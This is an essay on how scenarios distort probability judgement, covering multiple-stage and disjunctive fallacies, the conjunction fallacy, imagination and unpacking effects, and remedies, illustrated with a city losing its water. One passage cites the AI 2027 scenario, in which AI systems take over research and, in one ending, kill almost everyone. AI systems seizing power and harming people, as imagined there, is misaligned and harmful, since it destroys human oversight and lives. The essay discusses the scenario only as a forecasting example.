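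Adding up paths can also mislead. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that slightly overestimating each of many separate routes makes the total far too high. In the water case, an analyst might feel that any figure below 1 in 100 is false precision and give each of the fifty stories 0.01. The total is then 0.5, twenty-five times too high. According to the post, people rarely do this sum openly and instead just say that there are many ways for the thing to happen, which hides the overestimate.

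### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's stages can also mislead. In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent for all six, but Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, uses Silver's forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each one a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. Yudkowsky objects that people can make almost anything look improbable this way, including things that happen.

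The Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* divides the fallacy into several errors. The most basic is to multiply the probabilities of the stages without making each one conditional on passing the earlier stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied 25 per cent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver seems not to have allowed for this.

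Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but people who imagine a surprising success don't revise their other beliefs as much as they would if they saw it happen.

The water story shows how much can hide in a step. Suppose the analyst took the 0.4 for a slow reopening from the records of many water companies. Half of them are well run, with a 2 per cent chance that a generator fails and a 20 per cent chance of a slow reopening. The others are badly run, and their figures are 18 and 60 per cent. The averages are the 0.1 and 0.4 in the table. But if the generator has failed, there is a 90 per cent chance that the company is a badly run one, and the chance of a slow reopening becomes

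0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

The story's probability rises from 0.0004 to 0.00056. In a chain of ten steps that share a cause like this, the error could be very large.

Another error is to treat an optional stage as a requirement. Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the party convention, so he never had to survive Silver's last stage, the "Endgame". This error is particularly easy to make with a scenario, because its steps look like a list of requirements. The city can't lose its water unless both stations are out of action, but it can lose it without a storm, a flood or a broken generator. Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives the probability of that scenario. To get the probability of the outcome, the analyst has to multiply the probabilities of stages that every path must go through, or add up the probabilities of all the paths.

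People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so splitting any event into enough stages can make it look unlikely. A manager who wants to play down the danger could split the flood into four stages: the river rises, the culvert blocks, the water reaches the road, and it gets too deep for a lorry. If he gives each stage a reasonable-sounding 0.7, he gets 0.24 for the flood instead of 0.5. To get 0.5, the four figures would have to average about 0.84, and a cautious person may hesitate to write down four figures that high.

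The Trump example is less damning than it looks. Traders in March 2016 knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages, so the markets' 75 per cent isn't quite the figure Silver should have used in advance. Even with that figure, his answer would have been 0.5⁴ × 0.75, or about 5 per cent, which is still low. Arbital concedes that a low forecast in 2015 might not have been wrong, but it criticises the figures Silver gave for the later stages.

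Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death to revive them later, will work. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). His probabilities were conditional from the start. For instance, when he estimated the risk that his cryonics organisation would go out of business, he assumed that society had not collapsed first. He thought the only serious path to revival was to scan the brain and simulate it on a computer, and he put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1 per cent. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had set a probability above which he would sign up.

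He admitted one of the errors. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine several successes and take them fully into account, and thought this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Yudkowsky calls the approach a "doomed methodology" and recommends that nobody use it. Kaufman replies that businesses use it all the time to predict how many people will buy something. If 10,000 people visit a shop's website, 5 per cent of them put something in the basket and 40 per cent of those pay, the shop makes 200 sales. He says such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly.

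Kaufman is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, since the chain rule is a theorem. But his example is a favorable case for the method. The shop has watched thousands of customers at each stage, so its conditional probabilities come from counts, and it finds out within days if they are wrong. Nobody has counts like that for reviving the dead or for a first nuclear war. The water company is somewhere in between, because it can get a failure rate for generators but has to guess what its own managers would do in a storm.

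A record of outcomes is a useful check where one exists. If 500 similar companies have had 50 two-day losses of water in ten years, the rate is one loss per 100 company-years. An analyst whose list of stages gives an ordinary company a yearly probability of one in a million should doubt the list.

### Choosing the likeliest step every time

A scenario writer who tries to avoid an improbable story by always choosing the most likely next event will produce one that is too normal, as the forecaster Eli Lifland explained to Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. If there is a 3 per cent chance each month that something very strange happens, then in any one month the most likely outcome is that nothing strange does. But the chance of five years without anything strange is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16 per cent. Adding a strange event makes the story more typical, but critics can then point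 out that this particular event is very unlikely.

The method can also make everything happen too fast. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary on a scenario that Lifland co-wrote, connects this with the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take. Suppose a builder has ten jobs to do one after another, each with an 80 per cent chance of taking one week and a 20 per cent chance of taking three. A story that gives each job its most likely duration ends after ten weeks. The average total is fourteen weeks, and the chance of finishing in ten is only 11 per cent.

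In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. The group calls the scenario its best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, but also calls it "one of many possible futures". Its separate forecasts ran later than the story. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but thought it would probably take longer. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, put the even-chance date at 2028 and Lifland put it at 2031. The latest grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), estimates that real progress has been roughly 70 to 90 per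 cent as fast as in the scenario. It calls the part about mid-2026, when China starts to merge its AI projects, "more of a miss". This is evidence about the early steps, and the later ones still need their own conditional probabilities. In The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), the neurologist Steven Novella thinks the scenario unlikely although its basic elements are "all individually plausible". By the chain rule, both claims can be true, but we can't infer from either how likely such an ending is by some other path.

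### How much should a good story change anyone's mind?

Often a reader has no probability estimates for the steps and knows only that somebody has produced a plausible story. Bayes' rule shows how much that fact should change the reader's beliefs.

Call a two-day loss of water a live prospect if its chance is about 1 in 50 a year, and suppose that otherwise the chance is about 1 in 2,500. Before hearing any story, the reader gives a probability of 0.1 to its being a live prospect. Then a critic sets out to write a scenario, and a panel calls the result plausible. If L stands for "live prospect" and S for "the critic finds such a story", then

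P(L | S) = P(S | L) × P(L) / [P(S | L) × P(L) + P(S | not L) × P(not L)].

Suppose the critic is a good writer, who would succeed with probability 0.95 if the danger is live and 0.85 if it isn't. Then the new probability is

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.86 ≈ 0.11.

The reader has learned almost nothing, because a writer this good can produce a plausible story for almost anything. If the panel is stricter, so that the two figures are 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. How much the reader learns depends on the ratio between the two figures, which is only about 1.1 with the easy panel and 3 with the strict one.

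The yearly chance that the city will lose its water differs from both results. It started at 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0004, or about 0.0024. The story that passed the easy panel raises it to about 0.0026. The one that passed the strict panel more than doubles it, to about 0.0053, which is still only about 1 in 190.

These figures also assume that one critic tried once. If ten critics try independently and the reader hears only about a success, even the strict panel is nearly useless. When the danger isn't live, each critic has a 0.3 chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97. Hearing of a success therefore raises the probability that the danger is live only from 0.1 to 0.103. Kahn's $500 prize for a plausible route to general war had this weakness, because a prize attracts many attempts and people remember the winner.

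Failure can be more informative than success. If the good writer can't find a plausible story even for the easy panel, the probability of a live prospect falls from 0.1 to

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036.

That is a much bigger change than the rise from 0.1 to 0.11, and it is a reason to take seriously Schelling's difficulty inventing a believable path to nuclear war over Berlin. But nobody knows how often he would have failed if the danger had been real.

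All this depends on figures that nobody has measured. An organisation could estimate them by keeping the records that DeWeerd and deLeon lacked. The imaginary agency with 1,000 scenarios accepted 60 of the 68 that came true (88 per cent) and 540 of the 932 that didn't (58 per cent). The ratio of these two rates is about 1.5, so the agency's approval is weak evidence that a scenario will happen, raising the probability from 7 to 10 per cent. Its rejection is stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 2 per cent.

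A story can change someone's mind in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't cover. If a manager gives a two-day loss of water a probability of exactly zero, the rule can never raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. But a story might make him realize that zero was never justified, because he hadn't thought of a storm that could both close the road and cut the power.

He can then check a flood map. If it confirms that storms flood the road half the time, he should replace 0.01 with 0.5 in his calculation, which makes this path fifty times as probable. The map alone would justify this change, but without the story he might never have thought to check it.

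## What does imagining a scenario do to judgement?

A story about a flooded road gave the water company's manager a good reason to look at a flood map, which gave him a good reason to change his estimate. But in experiments since the 1970s, people have often judged a sequence of events more likely after reading, explaining or imagining it, even though they had learned no new facts. The effect doesn't appear every time, and sometimes imagining an event makes it seem less likely.

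### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in the following year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect ordinary averages.)

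The invasion and the suspension together can't be more probable than the suspension alone (the conjunction rule), yet adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate. Students in British Columbia made the same mistake about floods. One group put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent. Another group, asked about a Californian earthquake causing such a flood, put the chance at 3.1 per cent.

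Tversky and Kahneman call it a conjunction fallacy when someone compares the two versions directly and judges the longer one more likely. No forecaster in Istanbul did this, because each saw only one version. Perhaps the people who read about Poland realised that they had overlooked a way for relations to break down, and would have raised their estimate for the suspension too. In that case they learned something from the scenario, and the other group's 0.14 per cent was too low. The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but the figures don't show which group was further from the truth. The fact that relations didn't break down in 1983 doesn't settle it either, because both groups thought a break very unlikely.

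A question about heart attacks is better evidence that a causal link can distort judgement. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random from the men of British Columbia. They asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The students saw both statements, and it is well known that older men have more heart attacks, but 58 per cent chose the longer statement. When the longer statement gave the age of an unrelated Mr G. instead, only 29 per cent chose it. So the connection between age and heart attacks seems to account for about half of the errors.

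Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely the cause and effect are together, and that the first estimate biases the second upwards. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an invasion of Poland has one chance in 500, and that an invasion would bring a 50 per cent chance of a diplomatic break. The probability of both is 0.1 per cent, but a forecaster who starts from 50 per cent and adjusts downwards may settle on a figure that is much too high.

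Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another of their experiments, students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked several things the police might conclude. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 per cent did, although the version without a motive also covers revenge and self-defence. Critics need to know why each person in a scenario acts so that they can check each step, but stating the motive can also make a step more convincing than it should be.

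Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, set bounds on probabilities and establish that an outcome is feasible, which is the purpose of offering a scenario as a witness. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, partly because of the conjunction fallacy and partly because this method favours outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps. A plan with ten steps, each 93 per cent likely to succeed if the earlier ones have, has slightly less than an even chance of success. But its success makes one smooth story, while failure could come at any of the ten steps and looks unlikely at each.

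### What did people think the question meant?

The best-known conjunction problem is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second. The description sounds much more like a feminist than a bank teller, and Tversky and Kahneman think people judged the probability by this resemblance.

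The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that this may not be an error. Some statisticians hold that probability theory applies only to repeated events, not to whether one woman is a bank teller. In everyday language, "probable" can also mean plausible or credible. Someone who uses the word in its mathematical sense doesn't need the description of Linda to answer the question. But people normally assume that a speaker has a reason for telling them things, so they may choose a meaning that makes the description relevant.

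Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" in the problem to an imaginary person whose German was poor. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". In another study, with students in Salzburg, 88 per cent of those who answered only the probability question broke the rule, compared with 59 per cent of those who had first rated how typical Linda was of each group. The second group had just answered a question about resemblance, so they had less reason to think that "probable" meant the same thing. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 other students how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, nobody broke the rule.

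People who call a story probable when they mean it is credible haven't necessarily reasoned badly. But a planner who takes "probable" literally and builds a shelter will waste just as much money as if those people had reasoned badly.

Misunderstanding can't explain all the results, however. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people to choose a sequence of colours, which would win them $25 if it appeared somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The question did not contain the word "probability". One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent bet on the longer sequence, probably because its mix of colours was closer to the die's. Doctors also ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more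 likely than the unlikely symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors who answered a question about this, 60 said they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms as well.

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig thought that "bank tellers and feminists" might mean the two groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He predicted that the effect would disappear if the question said "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman asked different groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. The last row of the table comes from a repetition with 1,032 people, reported in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction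 bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021).

| Average estimate out of 100 | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one other question about Linda | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| With no other question | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| With five others, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 repetition, no other question | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

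Hertwig's wording removed the effect only in the second experiment. Kahneman suspected that people think more analytically when they see a description on its own, and rely on resemblance when they compare it with others. His explanation fits the first three rows but not the fourth, where people saw one description and the effect appeared with both wordings.

All participants also answered a similar question about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. The unlikely description was "Republicans", and the longer one was "Republicans and artists". There was no effect in the first experiment, but there was one in the third, and in the second it depended on the wording. In the 2021 replication, the average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists, which is the logically correct order. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of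 "and" doesn't explain the result for Linda, but that the effect may depend on the context. So adding a fitting detail doesn't always raise the estimate, and nobody can reliably predict when it will.

Counting cases helps people who can see both the detailed story and the bare outcome. It helps readers of a scenario less, because they normally see only the story and never have to estimate how likely the outcome is on its own.

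In *Improving scenario methodology*, Wright, Meadows and colleagues (2017) draw a conclusion more favourable to scenario planners. They think the conjunction fallacy supports the economist G. L. S. Shackle's view that people decide by plausibility rather than probability, and that they should. The experiments may support the claim that people do decide this way, but not the claim that they should. Betting on the longer sequence of colours felt natural to most students, but it gave them a smaller chance of winning.

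### Explaining an event that never happened

Scenario writers, unlike readers, have to explain how the events came about. Lee Ross and colleagues tested the effect of explaining an event in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977). They gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain something that had happened to the patient later, such as a suicide. The researchers then revealed that they had invented the event and didn't know what had become of the patient. People who had explained the event still rated it as more likely than people who hadn't explained it did. In another experiment, people knew from the beginning that the event was hypothetical, and explaining it still made it seem more likely. Scenario writers also know that their events are invented, but this doesn't seem to protect them from the effect.

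Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people to imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll found a similar effect with a college football team's coming season.

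In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter tested whether imagining a scenario affects what people later do. They told some householders in Tempe, Arizona, about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying them. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47 per cent of those who had imagined having it subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of those who had only heard about it. This isn't a clean test of judged likelihood, because imagining the service may simply make people want it. In other experiments in the same paper, people who imagined being arrested or winning a prize then thought it more likely that this would happen to them.

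Trying to imagine something can also make people think it less likely. Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told 120 women at Arizona State University about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, 1985). Some read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others that it caused symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with women who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the difficult ones thought they were less likely to. This second group seems to have treated the difficulty of imagining the illness as evidence that they were unlikely to catch it.

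An inflamed liver is hard to picture, but that doesn't make it rarer. Similarly, an author who struggles to write about an unfamiliar technology may conclude that nobody will build it, when the difficulty comes from the author knowing little engineering. Schelling's trouble finding a believable route to nuclear war over Berlin is better evidence, because he knew the subject well and the obstacles were in the decisions that leaders would have to make. Wright and colleagues describe Peter McKiernan's related worry that a detailed scenario of the near future may seem more plausible than one of the distant future just because people can build it from memories, which makes it easier to think about.

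Ease of imagining can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed the experiments and argued that someone who explains or imagines an event temporarily assumes that it is true. Meanwhile, they see the problem differently, interpret ambiguous evidence to fit the assumption and look for more evidence that supports it. Afterwards, they don't fully return to their original view.

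If the water company's manager assumes that the city has lost its water, the several attempts it took to start the generator at Station B last winter look like a warning. If he assumes that the city got through the storm, he notices instead that the generator always started in the end. An assumption can have this much influence because neither reading is absurd. A scenario writer still has to make one, since the method is to suppose something and work out what would follow. According to Koehler, the writer can counter the influence of one assumption by also working through a different one.

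### Missing branches

A scenario describes some causes and leaves out others. *Fault Trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, reports research on how people deal with the causes left out. A fault tree is a diagram that lists the ways something can go wrong, and the one in this research was for a car that won't start. It had six branches for particular problems, such as the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

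People who saw the whole tree put 7.8 per cent under "all other problems" and 39 per cent under three branches that Fischhoff and colleagues then removed. A group shown the shorter tree should have added that 39 per cent to "all other problems", making about 47 per cent, but put only 14 per cent there. When the other three branches were removed instead, the figure should have been about 61 per cent but was 23 per cent. Experienced car mechanics were also insensitive to missing branches.

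Classification may explain part of this. Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) argued that people may move a missing cause to one of the remaining branches. Someone who sees no branch for the battery, for example, might reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. This makes the 23 per cent weaker evidence of poor judgement, but vandalism doesn't fit easily under the fuel system or the battery.

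Government planners with five scenarios have a tree like this, but they have probably left out the branch for "something else". The officials who had planned for a Berlin crisis had no plan for the Wall. Adding detail to their scenarios would not have reminded them of that possibility, and might have made the set look more complete.

### Causes spelled out

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a theory around this kind of result in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

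P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s(A) is the support for A. If A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂, which can't both occur, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Spelling out the ways something can happen, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to make people judge it more likely. Unpacking reminds them of possibilities they had forgotten and draws more attention to the ones they had in mind.

Suppose the support for "the city will lose its water for two days in the next ten years" is 1, and the support for "it won't" is 9. The judged probability of losing water is the first number divided by the total, or 1/10. Someone then replaces the first description with a list of causes, shown here with the support for each: a storm (0.6), a burst main (0.5), contamination (0.4), a strike (0.3) and any other cause (0.5). The support for losing water now totals 2.3, so the judged probability rises to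 2.3/11.3, or about 0.20. It has roughly doubled, although nothing about the city has changed. If an engineer then listed the ways the company could keep the water running, and this raised the support for "it won't" to 14, the probability would fall to 2.3/16.3, or about 0.14.

Unpacking and the conjunction fallacy are different errors. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge one detailed way for an event to happen as more likely than the event itself. In unpacking, the probabilities they give the parts add up to more than the probability they give the whole, even if they rate each part as less likely than the whole. A set of scenarios can cause both errors.

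Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the percentage of deaths in the United States that had various causes. On average, the students attributed 58 per cent to natural causes, but when the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73 per cent. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32 to 53 per cent when accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes were listed separately. The true figures were about 92 per cent for natural causes and 8 per cent for unnatural ones, so listing the causes separately made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

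Readers who raise their estimate after reading several scenarios may therefore be correcting it or making a mistake. The list will make their estimate more accurate if they had overlooked ways for the city to lose its water, but less accurate if they already worried too much. They can't tell which is happening from how convincing the list feels.

### Experts with too many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting political forecasts from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divided them into "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and were quicker to doubt themselves. The foxes forecast better than the hedgehogs, though neither group did very well.

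He also ran scenario exercises, including one with experts on Canada when Quebec might have left the country. The experts considered possible futures and how each could come about, and estimated their probabilities. As they worked through the scenarios, they gave more and more of the futures a substantial probability. The futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but they added up to more.

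The exercise affected the foxes most. Tetlock argues that hedgehogs quickly dismiss a story that conflicts with their big idea, while foxes can see how almost any story might come true. A habit that had helped the foxes in ordinary forecasting made them more vulnerable to scenarios. Choosing open-minded people for a planning team may therefore make this problem worse.

Rescaling probabilities so that they add up to one doesn't fully undo the effect of imagining scenarios. Suppose a manager first gives a probability of 0.80 that the city's water supply will have no serious interruption in the next ten years, 0.15 that the worst will last less than two days, and 0.05 that it will last longer. After a day of scenarios he says 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so something has gone wrong. Dividing each figure by 1.40 gives 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. These figures are consistent, but the probability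 for the long interruption is still about four times what he gave that morning. Checking that the total is one would not detect this change.

Paul Schoemaker had more encouraging results in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), which looked at overconfidence, in this case the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. If a manager says he is 90 per cent sure that sales will be between £4 million and £5 million, and makes many such estimates, the true figure should fall inside his range nine times out of ten. For most people it falls inside much less often. Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges after working with several contrasting scenarios, but only if the scenarios were believable rather than extreme. He thought that people's tendency to believe a detailed story too readily counteracted their tendency to be too sure of their own expectations.

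Schoemaker and Tetlock may have observed the same process, in which imagining several futures makes each seem more possible. This is likely to help someone who had considered only one future, but someone who already gave reasonable weight to several may end up giving too much weight to all of them. The wider ranges in Schoemaker's result are better only if the original ones were too narrow. A forecast that sales will be between zero and £1 billion will almost always be right, but the range is too wide for planning production.

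Later evidence from practitioners gives Schoemaker less support. In field experiments, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found that experts who used a scenario tended to change their opinion of an investment according to how useful it would be in that scenario (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2015). Using several scenarios did not generally make the experts less confident, but it did make more of them favour flexible investments. That could still be a benefit, because a flexible investment is useful when nobody knows which future will come about.

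Researchers have only recently begun to ask for more experiments of this kind, and much of their work concerns the scenarios rather than their readers. *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) offers criteria for judging the quality of crisis scenarios, including creativity, and checks how far different people's ratings agree. Agreement between raters is useful, but it doesn't show that people judge risks better after reading a highly rated scenario. A creative and carefully written scenario might even mislead them more. In the 2025 experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, which did test judgement, asking for surprises widened people's thinking. It may do so in other settings too, but it doesn't show them how much weight to give the surprises.

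### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to word the question better. Tversky and Kahneman asked students in British Columbia about heart attacks in a survey of men, and varied the form of the question. An answer was an error if it gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one.

| What the students estimated | Students making the error |
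|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

This suggests asking people to estimate every part of a scenario before they estimate the whole. A planner could ask how many years in a thousand would bring a storm that cut the power at Station B, in how many of those the generator would also fail, and in how many years the city would lose its water for any reason. Someone who answered 5, 1 and 0 would probably notice the error, because the third number can't be smaller than the second. The method is less natural for an event such as a first nuclear war, because people have to imagine the thousand years too.

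Training in statistics helps only if people can see the two statements they need to compare. When shown only the two statements about Linda, 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, far fewer than among untrained students. When Tversky and Kahneman hid the two statements in a list of eight, about 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science made it. People who judge a scenario should therefore see the outcome alone written next to it.

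Discussion also reduces errors, at least on the Linda problem. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) offered people a small reward for the right answer and found fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had. Errors fell dramatically when people could consult one another, and fell further in groups of three than in pairs. Other experiments suggest that money alone helps only a little. But in the Linda problem, one person can prove the answer to the others. Engineers can agree that a scenario is less probable than its outcome, but they can't learn from discussion alone how often a generator fails in a storm.

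The evidence that making people think more slowly reduces their errors is mixed. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, asked 76 adults to think aloud while solving two kinds of problem. Thinking aloud reduced their errors about people like Linda, but not in a game with poker chips. In such a game, one player might have a bag of ten chips, two of them blue, and so a 20 per cent chance of drawing blue. A rival team has one player with the same chance and another with an 80 per cent chance, and both must draw blue. The team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, but some people still think the team is more likely to win. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had found that thinking aloud hardly helped even with Linda, unless people had also been asked how typical she was.

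Writing a rival scenario has better support. *Multiple Explanation* (1995), by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman, compared people who explained one possible outcome of an event with people who explained two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, even when the two weren't opposites, but only if the second seemed plausible. A planner who has described how the city loses its water should therefore describe just as carefully how it gets through the same storm, because an implausible story in which everything happens to go well is unlikely to help.

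Forming an opinion before starting to explain also seems to help. In *Social Explanation* (1983), Sherman and colleagues gave students information about a coming football game and asked them to explain a victory by one of the teams. Explaining a victory generally made it seem more likely, except to students who had already been forming an impression of the teams as they read and learned only afterwards that they would have to explain a victory. This is indirect evidence for writing down an estimate before reading a scenario, because the students weren't reading a long scenario or deciding how to spend money.

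A written estimate is useful even if it doesn't weaken the effect of the story. If the manager wrote 1 in 2,500 before reading about the flood and 1 in 50 afterwards, a colleague can ask which fact accounts for the difference. "The road to Station B floods in half of all storms" is a good answer, and the colleague can check it. If the manager can only say that he now sees how it could happen, he has a reason to stop calling it impossible, but not to rate it fifty times as probable.

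## Can an invented case teach what a real case teaches?

Kahn and Wiener proposed using scenarios as artificial "case histories" to make up "to some degree" for the shortage of real ones. People study these invented cases as if they were historical, asking why each side acted as it did and what else it could have done. They can use them to practise decisions and find out what their plans assume, but not to learn how crises usually end.

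### What nobody wrote down

For thirty years, American accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis did not mention that Soviet forces on the island had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they could have used against an invasion. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense during the crisis, learned this at a conference in Havana in 1992. The discovery made the invasion that some of Kennedy's advisers had recommended look far more dangerous.

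A real case contains facts that its first reporters didn't know, so later investigators can correct the lesson. Suppose someone had written a scenario in 1961 about Soviet missiles in Cuba without mentioning short-range weapons. Nobody could check an archive to find out whether the Soviet troops in that scenario had any, and the author could only decide to add some.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes mistakenly treating a novel as evidence. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a Vernor Vinge character who had advanced technology of this kind and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised he was arguing about the abilities of a man who had never existed and whose story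 was evidence only of what Vinge had chosen to write.

In a real case, the world also determines the outcome. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) draws on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who thought that a critic should trace the causes of a victory as far as possible and then treat the result as evidence of whatever remained hidden. If an outnumbered army wins and nobody can fully explain why, its victory is still evidence that something made up for the numbers. Rubel, who ran the war-gaming department at the US Naval War College, denies that a game result can be used this way. Designers often roll dice to represent everything they have left out, and a win that comes from a lucky roll is not evidence of a hidden advantage.

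A real outcome can mislead too, because it is only one of the things that might have happened. A company that takes a reckless risk and survives may look prudent. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn when "history is not generous with experience". They can learn more from the few events they have had by recording more details and collecting more interpretations. They can also treat events that nearly happened, or that someone has imagined, as additional experience.

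Near misses are partly real and partly imagined. A pilot who narrowly avoids another plane has shown that a collision could happen, but also that pilots can avoid one, and the airline has to decide which lesson to learn. The generator at Station B took several attempts to start last winter, which is evidence about the generator. The manager imagines two days without water if the last attempt had failed too. That imagined outage adds no evidence about the generator, although it may be a good reason to have someone look at the starter motor.

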